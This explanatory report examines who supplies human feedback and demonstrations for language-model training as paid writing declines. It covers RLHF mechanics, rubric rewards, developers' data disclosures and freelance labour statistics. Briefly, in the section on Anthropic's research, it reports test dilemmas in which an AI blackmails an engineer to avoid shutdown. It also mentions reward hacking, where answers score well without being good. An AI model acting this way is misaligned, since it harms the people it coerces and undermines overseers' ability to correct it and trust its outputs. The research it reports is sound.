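# Who supplies human feedback and demonstrations for AI training as paid writing work declines

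## How human feedback and demonstrations train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train it on a vast body of existing text. This phase, called pre-training, leaves the model fluent but not yet useful as an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, after pre-training alone. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then unrelated sentences about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

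A second phase, post-training, turns the text predictor into something that answers questions, partly using material from annotators. Annotators are paid to write, compare, grade or correct text so that developers can train or test a model; companies often call them "AI trainers" or "taskers". Many work through a data vendor, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, which recruits them and sells their work to developers. Some are writers who lost earlier jobs to the same technology. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Josh Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a former freelance journalist who moved into content marketing, found that AI had automated much of it, and ended up at Mercor. Models may therefore be shrinking a trade whose members help train them, and whether that weakens the training depends on what the annotators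 contribute.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with demonstrations and feedback from about 40 contractors.

OpenAI began with demonstrations, which are answers that people write for the model to imitate. An annotator reads a prompt (the request given to the model), such as "Write a story about a wise frog", and writes the story. OpenAI used demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts to adjust GPT-3, its main language model at the time, so that it became more likely to produce similar answers.

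The next step uses preference comparisons, which are judgements that one of two model answers is better than the other. Their attraction is that recognising a good answer usually takes less time than writing one. An annotator ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so 33,000 prompts gave far more than 33,000 comparisons.

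From these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired choices, connects the numbers to people's preferences. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the formula predicts that 50% of judgements will favour A. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so about 73% of judgements should favour A; a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap. The data is also comparative, and Lambert stresses that the answer an annotator chose need not be correct, only better than the alternative on the screen.

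Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when the annotator picks B. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two rewards closer together.

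The same arithmetic shows how bad annotation affects the reward model. Suppose that 73% of careful judgements favour A, and that random slips reverse one judgement in ten. The recorded share falls to about 68%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.78 instead of 1. A still ranks above B, and more comparisons will confirm it. If instead a third of the annotators secretly pass the question to one language model that always picks B, the recorded share for A drops to 49%. B now ranks above A, and more data from the same annotators would not correct this. Lambert gives a similar rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias.

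The last step, reinforcement learning, needs no annotators. The model generates answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Too much reinforcement learning yields answers that score well without being good, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model drifted from the version they had trained on demonstrations. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

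From then on, the reward model scores answers in place of the annotators, so their preferences affect the final model. If annotators tend to prefer longer or more flattering answers, the reward model will score such answers highly, and the final model will produce more of them.

Developers have since handed part of this human work to models. According to Lambert, synthetic data (training data that a model generates) has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, except for the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models write better answers than most people can supply at scale. Academic experiments find that AI feedback, in which a model does the comparing or grading, performs about as well as human feedback, yet leading developers still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's costs less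 than a cent. That developers pay a hundred times more suggests they see added value in human comparisons, though nobody outside these companies knows what mix of human and AI feedback goes into the latest models.

### Where no automatic test exists

Reinforcement learning does not need a reward model when a computer can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists the usual checks as an exact match with a known solution in mathematics and unit tests in programming, which run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Such checks are inexpensive and can be repeated without fatigue, but they work only when someone can establish the correct answer beforehand.

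Essays and advertisements have no single answer that a program can check. A program can count the words in an ad for a running shoe and confirm that the brand name appears, but it cannot test whether the ad works. *Writer-R1* (2026), which proposes a training method for writing, also notes that writing involves several qualities that interact. For example, a cut that makes a paragraph clearer may also make it colder. Dzieza traces a wave of hiring to this difference between work that a program can check and work that it can't. Models improved quickly at software engineering because they could learn by trial and error against automatic checks. Developers then tried to build substitutes for those checks in other fields, together paying billions of dollars to professionals who could write down what a good piece of work contains.

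The substitute is the rubric, a written checklist of what a good answer to a given request must contain. In the project Dzieza describes, hundreds of people wrote prompts, then an ideal response to each, then a detailed list of the criteria that defined that response. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria include listing exactly five artefacts and conveying intrigue and mystery. Anyone can check the first by counting, but the second is a matter of taste, which the rubric leaves to the person or model applying it.

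In training, a language model usually applies the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest scoring rule, which is to add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the sum of all the weights. For example, if there are three criteria with the paper's weights for "essential" (1.0), "important" (0.7) and "optional" (0.3), an answer that meets only the first and third scores 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. A unit test is the special case with a single criterion.

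In medicine, a model can write a grading rubric about as well as a person can, provided it has a good reference answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at the data vendor Scale AI, trained models on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics. Training with human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer and 32.0% for rubrics that a model wrote without one. Training with a model judge's simple 1-to-10 ratings of each answer gave 23.9%. The finding may not carry over to prose, where a reference answer is only one of many possible good essays.

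The more direct evidence on prose is less encouraging. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta's research laboratory, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from each of a set of well-regarded academic papers and had two strong models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, write replacements of similar length. The same models then judged the sections. In direct comparisons, they chose the machine-written section over the published one between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, the machine-written section scored higher every time. Those first rubrics listed the claims and results a section ought to mention, so a section scored well if it restated the whole paper and badly if it left things out on purpose.

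Li and colleagues then revised the instructions for generating rubrics until published sections outscored machine-written ones, and the reversal held on papers they had set aside. This required existing expert writing but no new annotation. The method assumes that the published section is better, so the reversal shows only that a rubric can distinguish the two, not that it measures quality. Still, training the next model with an uncorrected model judge would have pushed it towards the machine-written style. Li and colleagues also argue that a reward model built on non-experts' rankings cannot reliably recognise writing better than those annotators can recognise. If both points are right, developers have a reason to keep paying skilled people to judge writing, even though models now do much of the writing itself.

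### Extension, evidence and authority

When skilled annotators become scarce, what a developer loses depends on how it used their judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for these judgements.

In the *extension* role, annotators apply the designers' own beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Designers may overrule judgements they disagree with. In the *evidence* role, annotators give designers an independent reason to believe something, either about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the *authority* role, annotators help decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it matches any independent standard. In Coyne's view, a lone annotator lacks this authority,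 but a random or representative group might have it if the developer has agreed to be bound by the group's decision.

Coyne reads InstructGPT as extension, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's early RLHF work looks more like evidence, because Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. For tone and style, Coyne recommends extension, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like, because no fact determines the right choice and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound.

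A professional writer or editor can extend the designers' judgement by learning a company's style guide, and can supply evidence by spotting a muddled argument or a false note that other readers miss. Expertise gives them no claim to authority. An average user is poorly placed to judge craft but can, as part of a representative sample, provide evidence of what readers prefer. Only as part of such a sample could that user share in authority. A model can extend its designers' judgement by applying principles they wrote, and Coyne allows that it can also supply a kind of evidence, drawn from the human text in its training. It can't represent a public because it doesn't belong to one, so the closest it comes to authority is applying principles that a representative body of people has chosen.

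These differences matter for covert model use, in which an annotator passes off a language model's output or judgement as their own. The harm is limited under extension and fairly easy to detect. Designers can compare a sample of the judgements with their own, and if the two agree, it hardly matters where the judgements came from. The harm is greater under evidence, because agreement among ten annotators means little if six of them consulted the same model. Designers who check quality by measuring agreement might even see it rise. A substituted judgement is worthless under authority, even when it matches what the person would have said, because the model had no standing to give it. Judging whether an essay is good probably mixes extension and evidence, and the supply of independent, skilled readers matters more the closer the task is to evidence.

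### The chain of claims

The worry about a shrinking writing profession combines five claims that need separate evidence, because some can be true without the others. For example, annotators could secretly use models even if writers' employment were stable.

1. **Paid writing shrinks.** Employers and clients buy less writing from people, and language models are a substantial cause. A general slump in hiring would look similar from a distance.
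2. **Displaced writers become annotators.** At first this would help developers, because it puts more skilled readers on the market at lower pay. The claim therefore works against the rest of the chain in the short run.
3. **Some of them use models covertly.** Low pay, tight deadlines and work that a chatbot can imitate all give annotators a motive. How many act on it is an empirical matter, and the rate may differ between writing an answer and choosing between two.
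4. **The signal degrades.** For this to follow, the covert judgements must be numerous enough and biased enough to change what the reward model learns, and the developer's checks must miss them. A related fear is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when developers train models repeatedly on model output.
5. **Too few new experts come up.** Writers learn their craft partly in junior jobs, so if those jobs disappear, the people now able to tell good prose from fluent prose will retire without successors. This is the slowest of the five to show itself. It would also be the hardest to reverse, unless rubrics drawn from existing writing can take the experts' place.

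## What developers' own papers say about who supplied the data

A shortage of skilled annotators would matter more the more developers still rely on people for text and judgements. The most direct evidence of that reliance is in developers' papers about their own training data. Papers from 2022 reported the number of annotators, the tests used to select them and their agreement rates. Later papers describe less human writing and more machine writing, and most of the largest companies now publish little about their annotators.

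### The annotators of 2022

OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers checked how often the results matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. This was the only part of the test that measured writing skill. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement and a writing grade of 6.

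Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, ahead of Americans at 17%. More than a third had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. The published results do not cover occupation, so they don't show whether any of the contractors had worked as writers.

The contractors' demonstrations were short. The median length was 18 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and produces), or about 13 words, for prompts written by contractors, and 39 tokens for prompts from OpenAI's customers. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of demonstrations gives a total of only about 620,000 tokens, or perhaps 470,000 words, which is the length of five novels, or about 12,000 words per contractor.

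OpenAI's screened annotators agreed with one another on the better answer 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers were equally hard to judge, this would mean that each annotator chose the more popular answer about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A second group from the same vendors, whom OpenAI did not screen, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so screening evidently did not raise agreement. Preferences also carried over from one group of contractors to another. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the annotators predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose choices were used in training. But all these people were recruited through the same two channels, so the result does not show that a professional editor would have chosen the same answers.

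Anthropic selected people partly for how they wrote, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It invited US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would be good judges of answers. They reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They also hired freelancers on Upwork after a similar light check.

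If that guess is right, losing good writers would also mean losing good judges, but Anthropic never tested it. The researchers' own choices matched the workers' about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor; chance agreement would be 50%. Since there was no comparison group of weaker writers, the low figure does not show that writing skill was a bad guide to judgment. The workers also often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Anthropic had not expected them to do much fact-checking, and writing skill would not have helped them notice the broken links.

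The resulting dataset held about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 about helpfulness and 44,000 about harm. The workers wrote their own side of each conversation and models wrote all the replies, so even in 2022 one of the two best-documented datasets contained no demonstrations (human-written answers for a model to imitate).

### Principles and synthetic data

Eight months later Anthropic removed people from part of the judging as well. *Constitutional AI* (2022) described an assistant trained without any human labels for harmlessness. People wrote a few pages of principles, called a "constitution", and a model used them to criticise and revise its own answers. In reinforcement learning, model-generated labels then replaced the tens of thousands of human comparisons earlier used for harmlessness. Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness, and wrote that it wanted to make human supervision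 more efficient without removing it entirely.

Meta bought human judgements on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 27,540 demonstrations and more than a million comparisons. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations because the model's answers were by then often as good as the ones annotators wrote, and it moved the annotation effort to comparisons. This is an early case of a developer deciding that ordinary annotators were more useful for judging answers than for writing them.

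A year later, Nvidia reported a far smaller human contribution in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). It used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half as demonstrations and half to train a reward model and tune preferences. Models generated more than 98% of the post-training data. Nvidia used the reward model to filter and rank this synthetic data, so a consistent mistake in the annotators' judgements could have affected many times more examples than they judged.

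### Annotators with permission to consult a model

In 2025 the Chinese company Skywork AI included the use of language models in its instructions to annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company gathered 40 million pairs of compared answers from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million of them to train a series of reward models.

In the first of two stages, people labelled a "gold" set of pairs, and language models labelled a "silver" set after seeing similar gold examples. Skywork trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it against the gold ones, and looked for new pairs resembling those the model had got wrong. It ran eight rounds of this process. In the second stage, language models and reward models sorted the remaining pairs without human labelling. The first stage covered about a million pairs, so people checked at most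 4% of the final 26 million, though, as at Nvidia, their labels guided how the models handled the rest.

The annotators could use search engines, general-purpose language models and specialised models for mathematics or code. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and get a model to run code. They were not allowed to leave the whole decision to a model and remained responsible for the final label. Liu and colleagues still call the result human annotation. In the main text, they do not report the number of annotators, their backgrounds or how often the annotators agreed.

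Because Skywork openly permitted this help, it could measure how useful the help was, which is hard to do when annotators conceal it. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. The reward model's average score on a group of standard tests was 71.0 before the new labels.

- With only the conversation and the two answers in front of the annotators, the score rose to 71.4.
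- With model-written notes on the type of task and the qualities of a good answer, it rose to 72.1.
- With the full rules and tools, it rose to 74.2.

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided annotators may be noise. The gain from the full rules is too large to be noise. But those rules introduced search engines, language models and detailed guidance all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the language models. In a separate experiment, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points, which suggests that the people contributed something. Stronger models than those available in 2025 might do better.

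The tests give considerable weight to facts, mathematics, code and safety, where annotators can use outside tools to settle a disagreement. Annotators have no independent way to check a language model's opinion of prose, so permitted assistance may help less with it, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Training stories written by a model

Anthropic has since trained models on fiction, which a professional writer might have expected to supply. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude, the company's model, from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, including one in which an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers trained versions of Claude on three kinds of text, all written by models: documents about its constitution (by now a much longer statement of its values), stories about AIs behaving well,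 and conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem.

For the advice conversations, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and generated scenarios for them. Claude drafted and reviewed the user's question, then wrote a first answer. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. This edit mattered most. Without it, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test runs, compared with about 1% for the full process.

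The quantities are also far larger than those of 2022. The advice conversations came to 3 million tokens, and one set of about 12,000 stories came to 30 million, nearly 50 times the text in all the InstructGPT demonstrations. Adding the stories to other synthetic documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5.

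The constitution was the main human-written text behind this training data. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, describe it as a 20,000-word document with a direct role in Claude's training. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, said in a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School that he had helped write it. So a few Anthropic employees wrote the constitution, and models expanded it into millions of words of training text.

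Kutasov and colleagues compared machine-written datasets only with one another, so their results do not show whether good human storytellers would have done better or worse. Most of the data Anthropic used to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was still ordinary RLHF data from chats, though the researchers do not say how much of it came from people. The reward model of the time did not work well on the new dilemmas, and using it to select training examples worked worse than instructing a language model to select them.

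The table sets these datasets side by side.

| Year | Data | What people supplied | Who they were | What models supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts; rankings for 33,000 | About 40 screened contractors | The answers that people ranked |
| 2022 | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | About 162,000 comparisons; one side of each chat | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers, selected partly for their writing | All replies |
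| 2022 | Constitutional AI | Principles; helpfulness comparisons | Researchers and annotators | All harmlessness labels |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 27,540 demonstrations; over 1 million comparisons | Annotators hired through vendors | The answers that people compared |
| 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | About 20,000 examples | Annotators | Over 98% of post-training data |
| 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Checks on at most 1 million of 26 million pairs | Annotators using search engines and language models | Sorting of at least 96% of pairs |
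| 2026 | Claude experiments | The constitution; instructions for generating text | Anthropic staff | All stories, documents and advice conversations |

The direction is fairly clear, but the rows do not form a single series because they come from five companies with different aims. For instance, Skywork was building reward models, while the 2026 experiments dealt with one kind of misbehaviour. A company could also use synthetic stories for ethics while still buying large numbers of human comparisons for style.

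### Professionals who write the tests

Highly qualified people are easier to find in papers about evaluating finished models. In 2022 OpenAI used the same team of contractors to produce training data and run its main evaluations, but its more recent tests rely on people with specialist careers.

For the HealthBench medical conversations, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. Models generated some of the conversations, so here too the people mainly supplied the standard for judging text. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, built *GDPval* from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, including editors and journalists. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average and turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Other professionals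 then compared the models' results with those of human experts.

OpenAI therefore saw a use for experienced editors in judging whether a model can do an editor's job, but this does not show that editors trained the model. A test needs a few hundred or a few thousand careful judgements, so a company can afford to pay specialists for those while using much cheaper data for training. Testing and training are not fully separate, since developers also train models with rubrics. But readers cannot tell from a paper's account of who worked on a test who, if anyone, wrote the rubrics used in training.

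### What developers no longer disclose

The best measure of disclosure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, with one point for each item that a company adequately disclosed. Three items concern data from people:

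- the five largest sources of new human-generated data;
- the instructions given to the people who produced it;
- those people's pay, location and labour protections.

The three questions about annotators belong to a group of 12 items on how companies acquire data, for which the average score was 31%. OpenAI scored one out of 12 (8%), so it left at least two of the three questions unanswered. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero, so they answered none. Anthropic scored three, and Google and Meta scored four each, but these group scores do not show whether any of those points were for annotation. IBM scored all 12, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 11.

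A company can score high without having many annotators to describe. In the 2024 edition, several companies newly disclosed that they used no data labour. The average score across all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but part of the fall may come from harder questions, because Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the items and made others stricter.

Other signs of growing secrecy do not depend on the scoring. According to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published the one for Gemini 2.5 late. Two years earlier, Meta had published exact counts of demonstrations and comparisons for Llama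 2. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. IBM's full marks show that disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses and advertises its models as trustworthy. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties are due to begin in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected the requirement to bring some improvement, though developers need not state in the summary who the annotators were or what they earned.

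Because of this silence, the published papers may also exaggerate how far models have replaced people, especially at the companies with the most money to spend on annotators. Nvidia and Skywork released their reward models publicly and had little reason to hide how they made them. A company that spends heavily on human judgements and sees them as a competitive advantage has good reason not to disclose them.

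## What labour statistics show about paid writing

Paid writing is declining in some trades but not in others. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, clients on freelance platforms have posted far fewer small commercial writing jobs, such as blog posts and company profiles. Official US figures show no comparable fall in the number of people working as writers. Both can be true because platforms record jobs, while the government counts people, including freelancers who have lost half their clients.

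### Measuring the effect of ChatGPT

If writing jobs fall after ChatGPT appears, the cause might be a weak economy or clients leaving the platform. Economists therefore compare the change in writing jobs with the change in jobs that ChatGPT should hardly affect. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the comparison group to estimate what would have happened to writing without ChatGPT. It works only if the two kinds of work would otherwise have followed similar trends. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they check whether the trends were similar before ChatGPT appeared.

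*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) applied this method to about 1.2 million job posts on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Its writing category included editing, proofreading and ghostwriting. The comparison group was data entry, video services and audio services, which the paper classes as manual work. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, writing posts had fallen by about 30% relative to that group, compared with 21% for software and web development and 10% for engineering.

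The averages in the paper show roughly where the 30% comes from. In a typical country and week, writing posts fell to about 0.61 of their earlier level, while posts in the comparison group fell to about 0.88. Dividing 0.61 by 0.88 gives about 0.7, so there were roughly 30% fewer writing posts than there would have been if writing had followed the comparison group. The same arithmetic gives a fall of 22% with data entry as the only comparison, and 34% with video or audio alone. The size of the estimate therefore depends a good deal on the comparison, but each comparison shows a fall.

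A post is also only an offer of work. On this platform, as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire.

### What freelance writers lost

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the jobs freelancers got, using the public work histories of 79,322 people on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers offering writing, proofreading and copyediting with those in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers started 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less.

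These losses look much smaller than a 30% fall in posts, partly because the data end only five months after the release and partly because of how Hui and colleagues measured the change. A writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 10% of its earlier level, which implies that only about 12 writers in 100 had been starting a new job in a typical month. When most monthly figures are zero, the researchers' formula for turning changes into percentages can make a larger proportional loss look small, so the 10% is probably a better guide than the 2%.

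The study may also understate the damage because it leaves out writers who no longer had active profiles in April 2023. But Hui and colleagues could not see work outside Upwork, and some writers may have made up the loss there.

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) give the most detail on kinds of writing. They sorted more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. They labelled each group, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, by what ChatGPT could do at its release. In 12 groups, mostly writing and translation, a non-expert with ChatGPT could match a professional. In 59 it could help an expert work much faster, and in 45 it made little difference.

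Posts in the 12 replaceable groups fell by 24% relative to posts for unaffected skills, but much of that gap came from a 17% rise in the unaffected posts. Replaceable posts themselves fell by 7% by the paper's calculation, which adds the two changes, or by 11% if the changes are multiplied. This decline came mainly from projects expected to last three weeks or less.

The average hides large differences between kinds of writing:

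| Type of work | Change in posts relative to unaffected skills |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Writing about real estate | −52% |
| Translation of Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content | −20% |
| Fiction, editing, scripts for explainer videos, Spanish translation and localisation | No significant fall |

Teutloff and colleagues advise caution about these separate estimates because some may reflect trends that began before ChatGPT. "No significant fall" means only that the estimated change was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

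Applicants per post rose by about 22% relative to unaffected skills, nearly all of it because there were fewer posts. Clients' stated budgets did not change significantly, so writers in this period seem to have been affected more by fewer jobs than by lower pay, though the data do not include what clients finally paid.

The decline has continued since. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as all posts between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Over the following year, content writing dropped from about 1.8% of posts to 1.3%. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in the paper's sample, which excluded schoolwork.

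Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the message that AI still leaves plenty for freelancers to do. Their figures on writing run against that message, which makes them easier to believe. The report also shows that heavy use of ChatGPT does not always go with falling demand. Of 63 categories of work, 20 did not fit the pattern, including six that gained share on Upwork even though people often used ChatGPT for them.

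Offering AI-assisted writing does not look like an easy way for writers to replace lost work. Among posts that asked for AI skills or tools, tasks involving AI-generated written content made up a smaller share in 2025 than in 2023, while video production and marketing automation made up larger shares.

### Employees and the youngest workers

Freelance platforms are a small and unusual part of the labour market. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, points out that these platforms mostly handle short contracts with individuals and so leave out work that teams do inside companies.

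The most recent evidence on employees comes from ADP, a US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

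Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing many more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The study's exposed occupations also include software development and customer service, so its results are not specific to writers, and its payroll records leave out the self-employed. For writing, it supports only the narrower inference that employers have been filling fewer junior positions in work that language models can partly do. Other researchers rank writing among the most exposed occupations.

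Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In an earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they also adjusted for changes in each firm's overall employment. With that adjustment, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024, at least a year after freelance writing posts began to fall. The delay is plausible because a client can stop buying blog posts at once, while an employer cuts staff by not replacing people who leave. However, a longer delay also means that other causes could have contributed to the decline.

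Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found average effects on pay and working hours close to zero. But those averages could hide losses in a small trade such as copywriting, or among people who were never hired.

### Official counts and surveys

*Writers and Authors*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation, lists 140,300 jobs for 2025, a figure that combines novelists, copywriters, bloggers and screenwriters. The 2024 figure was 135,400, according to Best Writing, a website for writers that reprints official figures. Small annual changes can come from sampling or revisions, so the increase is weak evidence of growth, but it's hard to reconcile with a collapse in writing jobs.

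The longer-term figures are similar. About 65% of the 140,300 writers were self-employed, which leaves around 49,000 employees. In a separate survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 44,240 salaried writers in May 2020, early in the pandemic.

Writers' median pay rose by 21.7% between 2019 and 2025, to $76,910 a year, slightly less than the 24.5% rise for the median occupation, according to Wagedex, a site that analyses official wage data. Neither figure allows for inflation. The pay survey covers only employees, so it misses freelancers, who make up most of the profession and have the least protection when clients use a chatbot instead.

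A year ago the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that writers' jobs would grow by 4% over ten years. It now projects a loss of about 500 jobs by 2035, effectively no change, and expects AI to dampen demand. It also projects a 1% fall in editors' jobs. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total US employment will grow by 3.5% over the same decade.

A flat projection is not strong evidence that writers' jobs are safe. The Bureau adjusts its projections for new technology conservatively, for example when it sees convincing evidence of a long-term change, so they tend to lag behind rapid change. Even with no growth, it expects about 11,900 openings for writers each year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation.

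Surveys can reach the self-employed writers whom payroll and pay data miss. University of Cambridge researchers surveyed UK novelists in 2025, and authors' societies question their own members. But writers choose whether to respond, and those who have lost income have more reason to answer questions about AI. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 novelists have lost income, and that half of them answer, compared with a tenth of the others. The survey receives 180 answers, 100 of them from novelists who lost income, so 56% of respondents report a loss when the true share is 20%. Such surveys can show what has happened to particular writers, but they are a poor guide to how common those experiences are.

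### Whether AI caused the decline

AI is probably a substantial cause of the decline in short commercial writing work. Hui and colleagues also studied freelance designers and illustrators, whose monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2% after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022. Writers' losses after ChatGPT were almost the same. A general downturn is a less likely explanation, because it would have had to hit the two groups at different times, each soon after the release of a tool that could do their work.

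Smaller checks support the same conclusion. Teutloff and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared in May 2022 and found no effect. Demand for translation fell more for Western European languages than for Arabic and Hebrew, which matches what language models were good at. Demirci and colleagues found that posts fell further in the kinds of work people most often searched for together with "ChatGPT".

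Interest rates are the main rival explanation. Central banks raised them sharply in 2022 and 2023, and companies under pressure often cut marketing first. A comparison group controls for a slump that affects all freelance work equally, but not for one that hits marketing harder. Real-estate writing is an example. Home sales slowed as mortgages became more expensive, so part of the 52% fall may be unrelated to AI.

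Interest rates explain less of the payroll evidence. The occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations, such as those in construction. The gap among young workers also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

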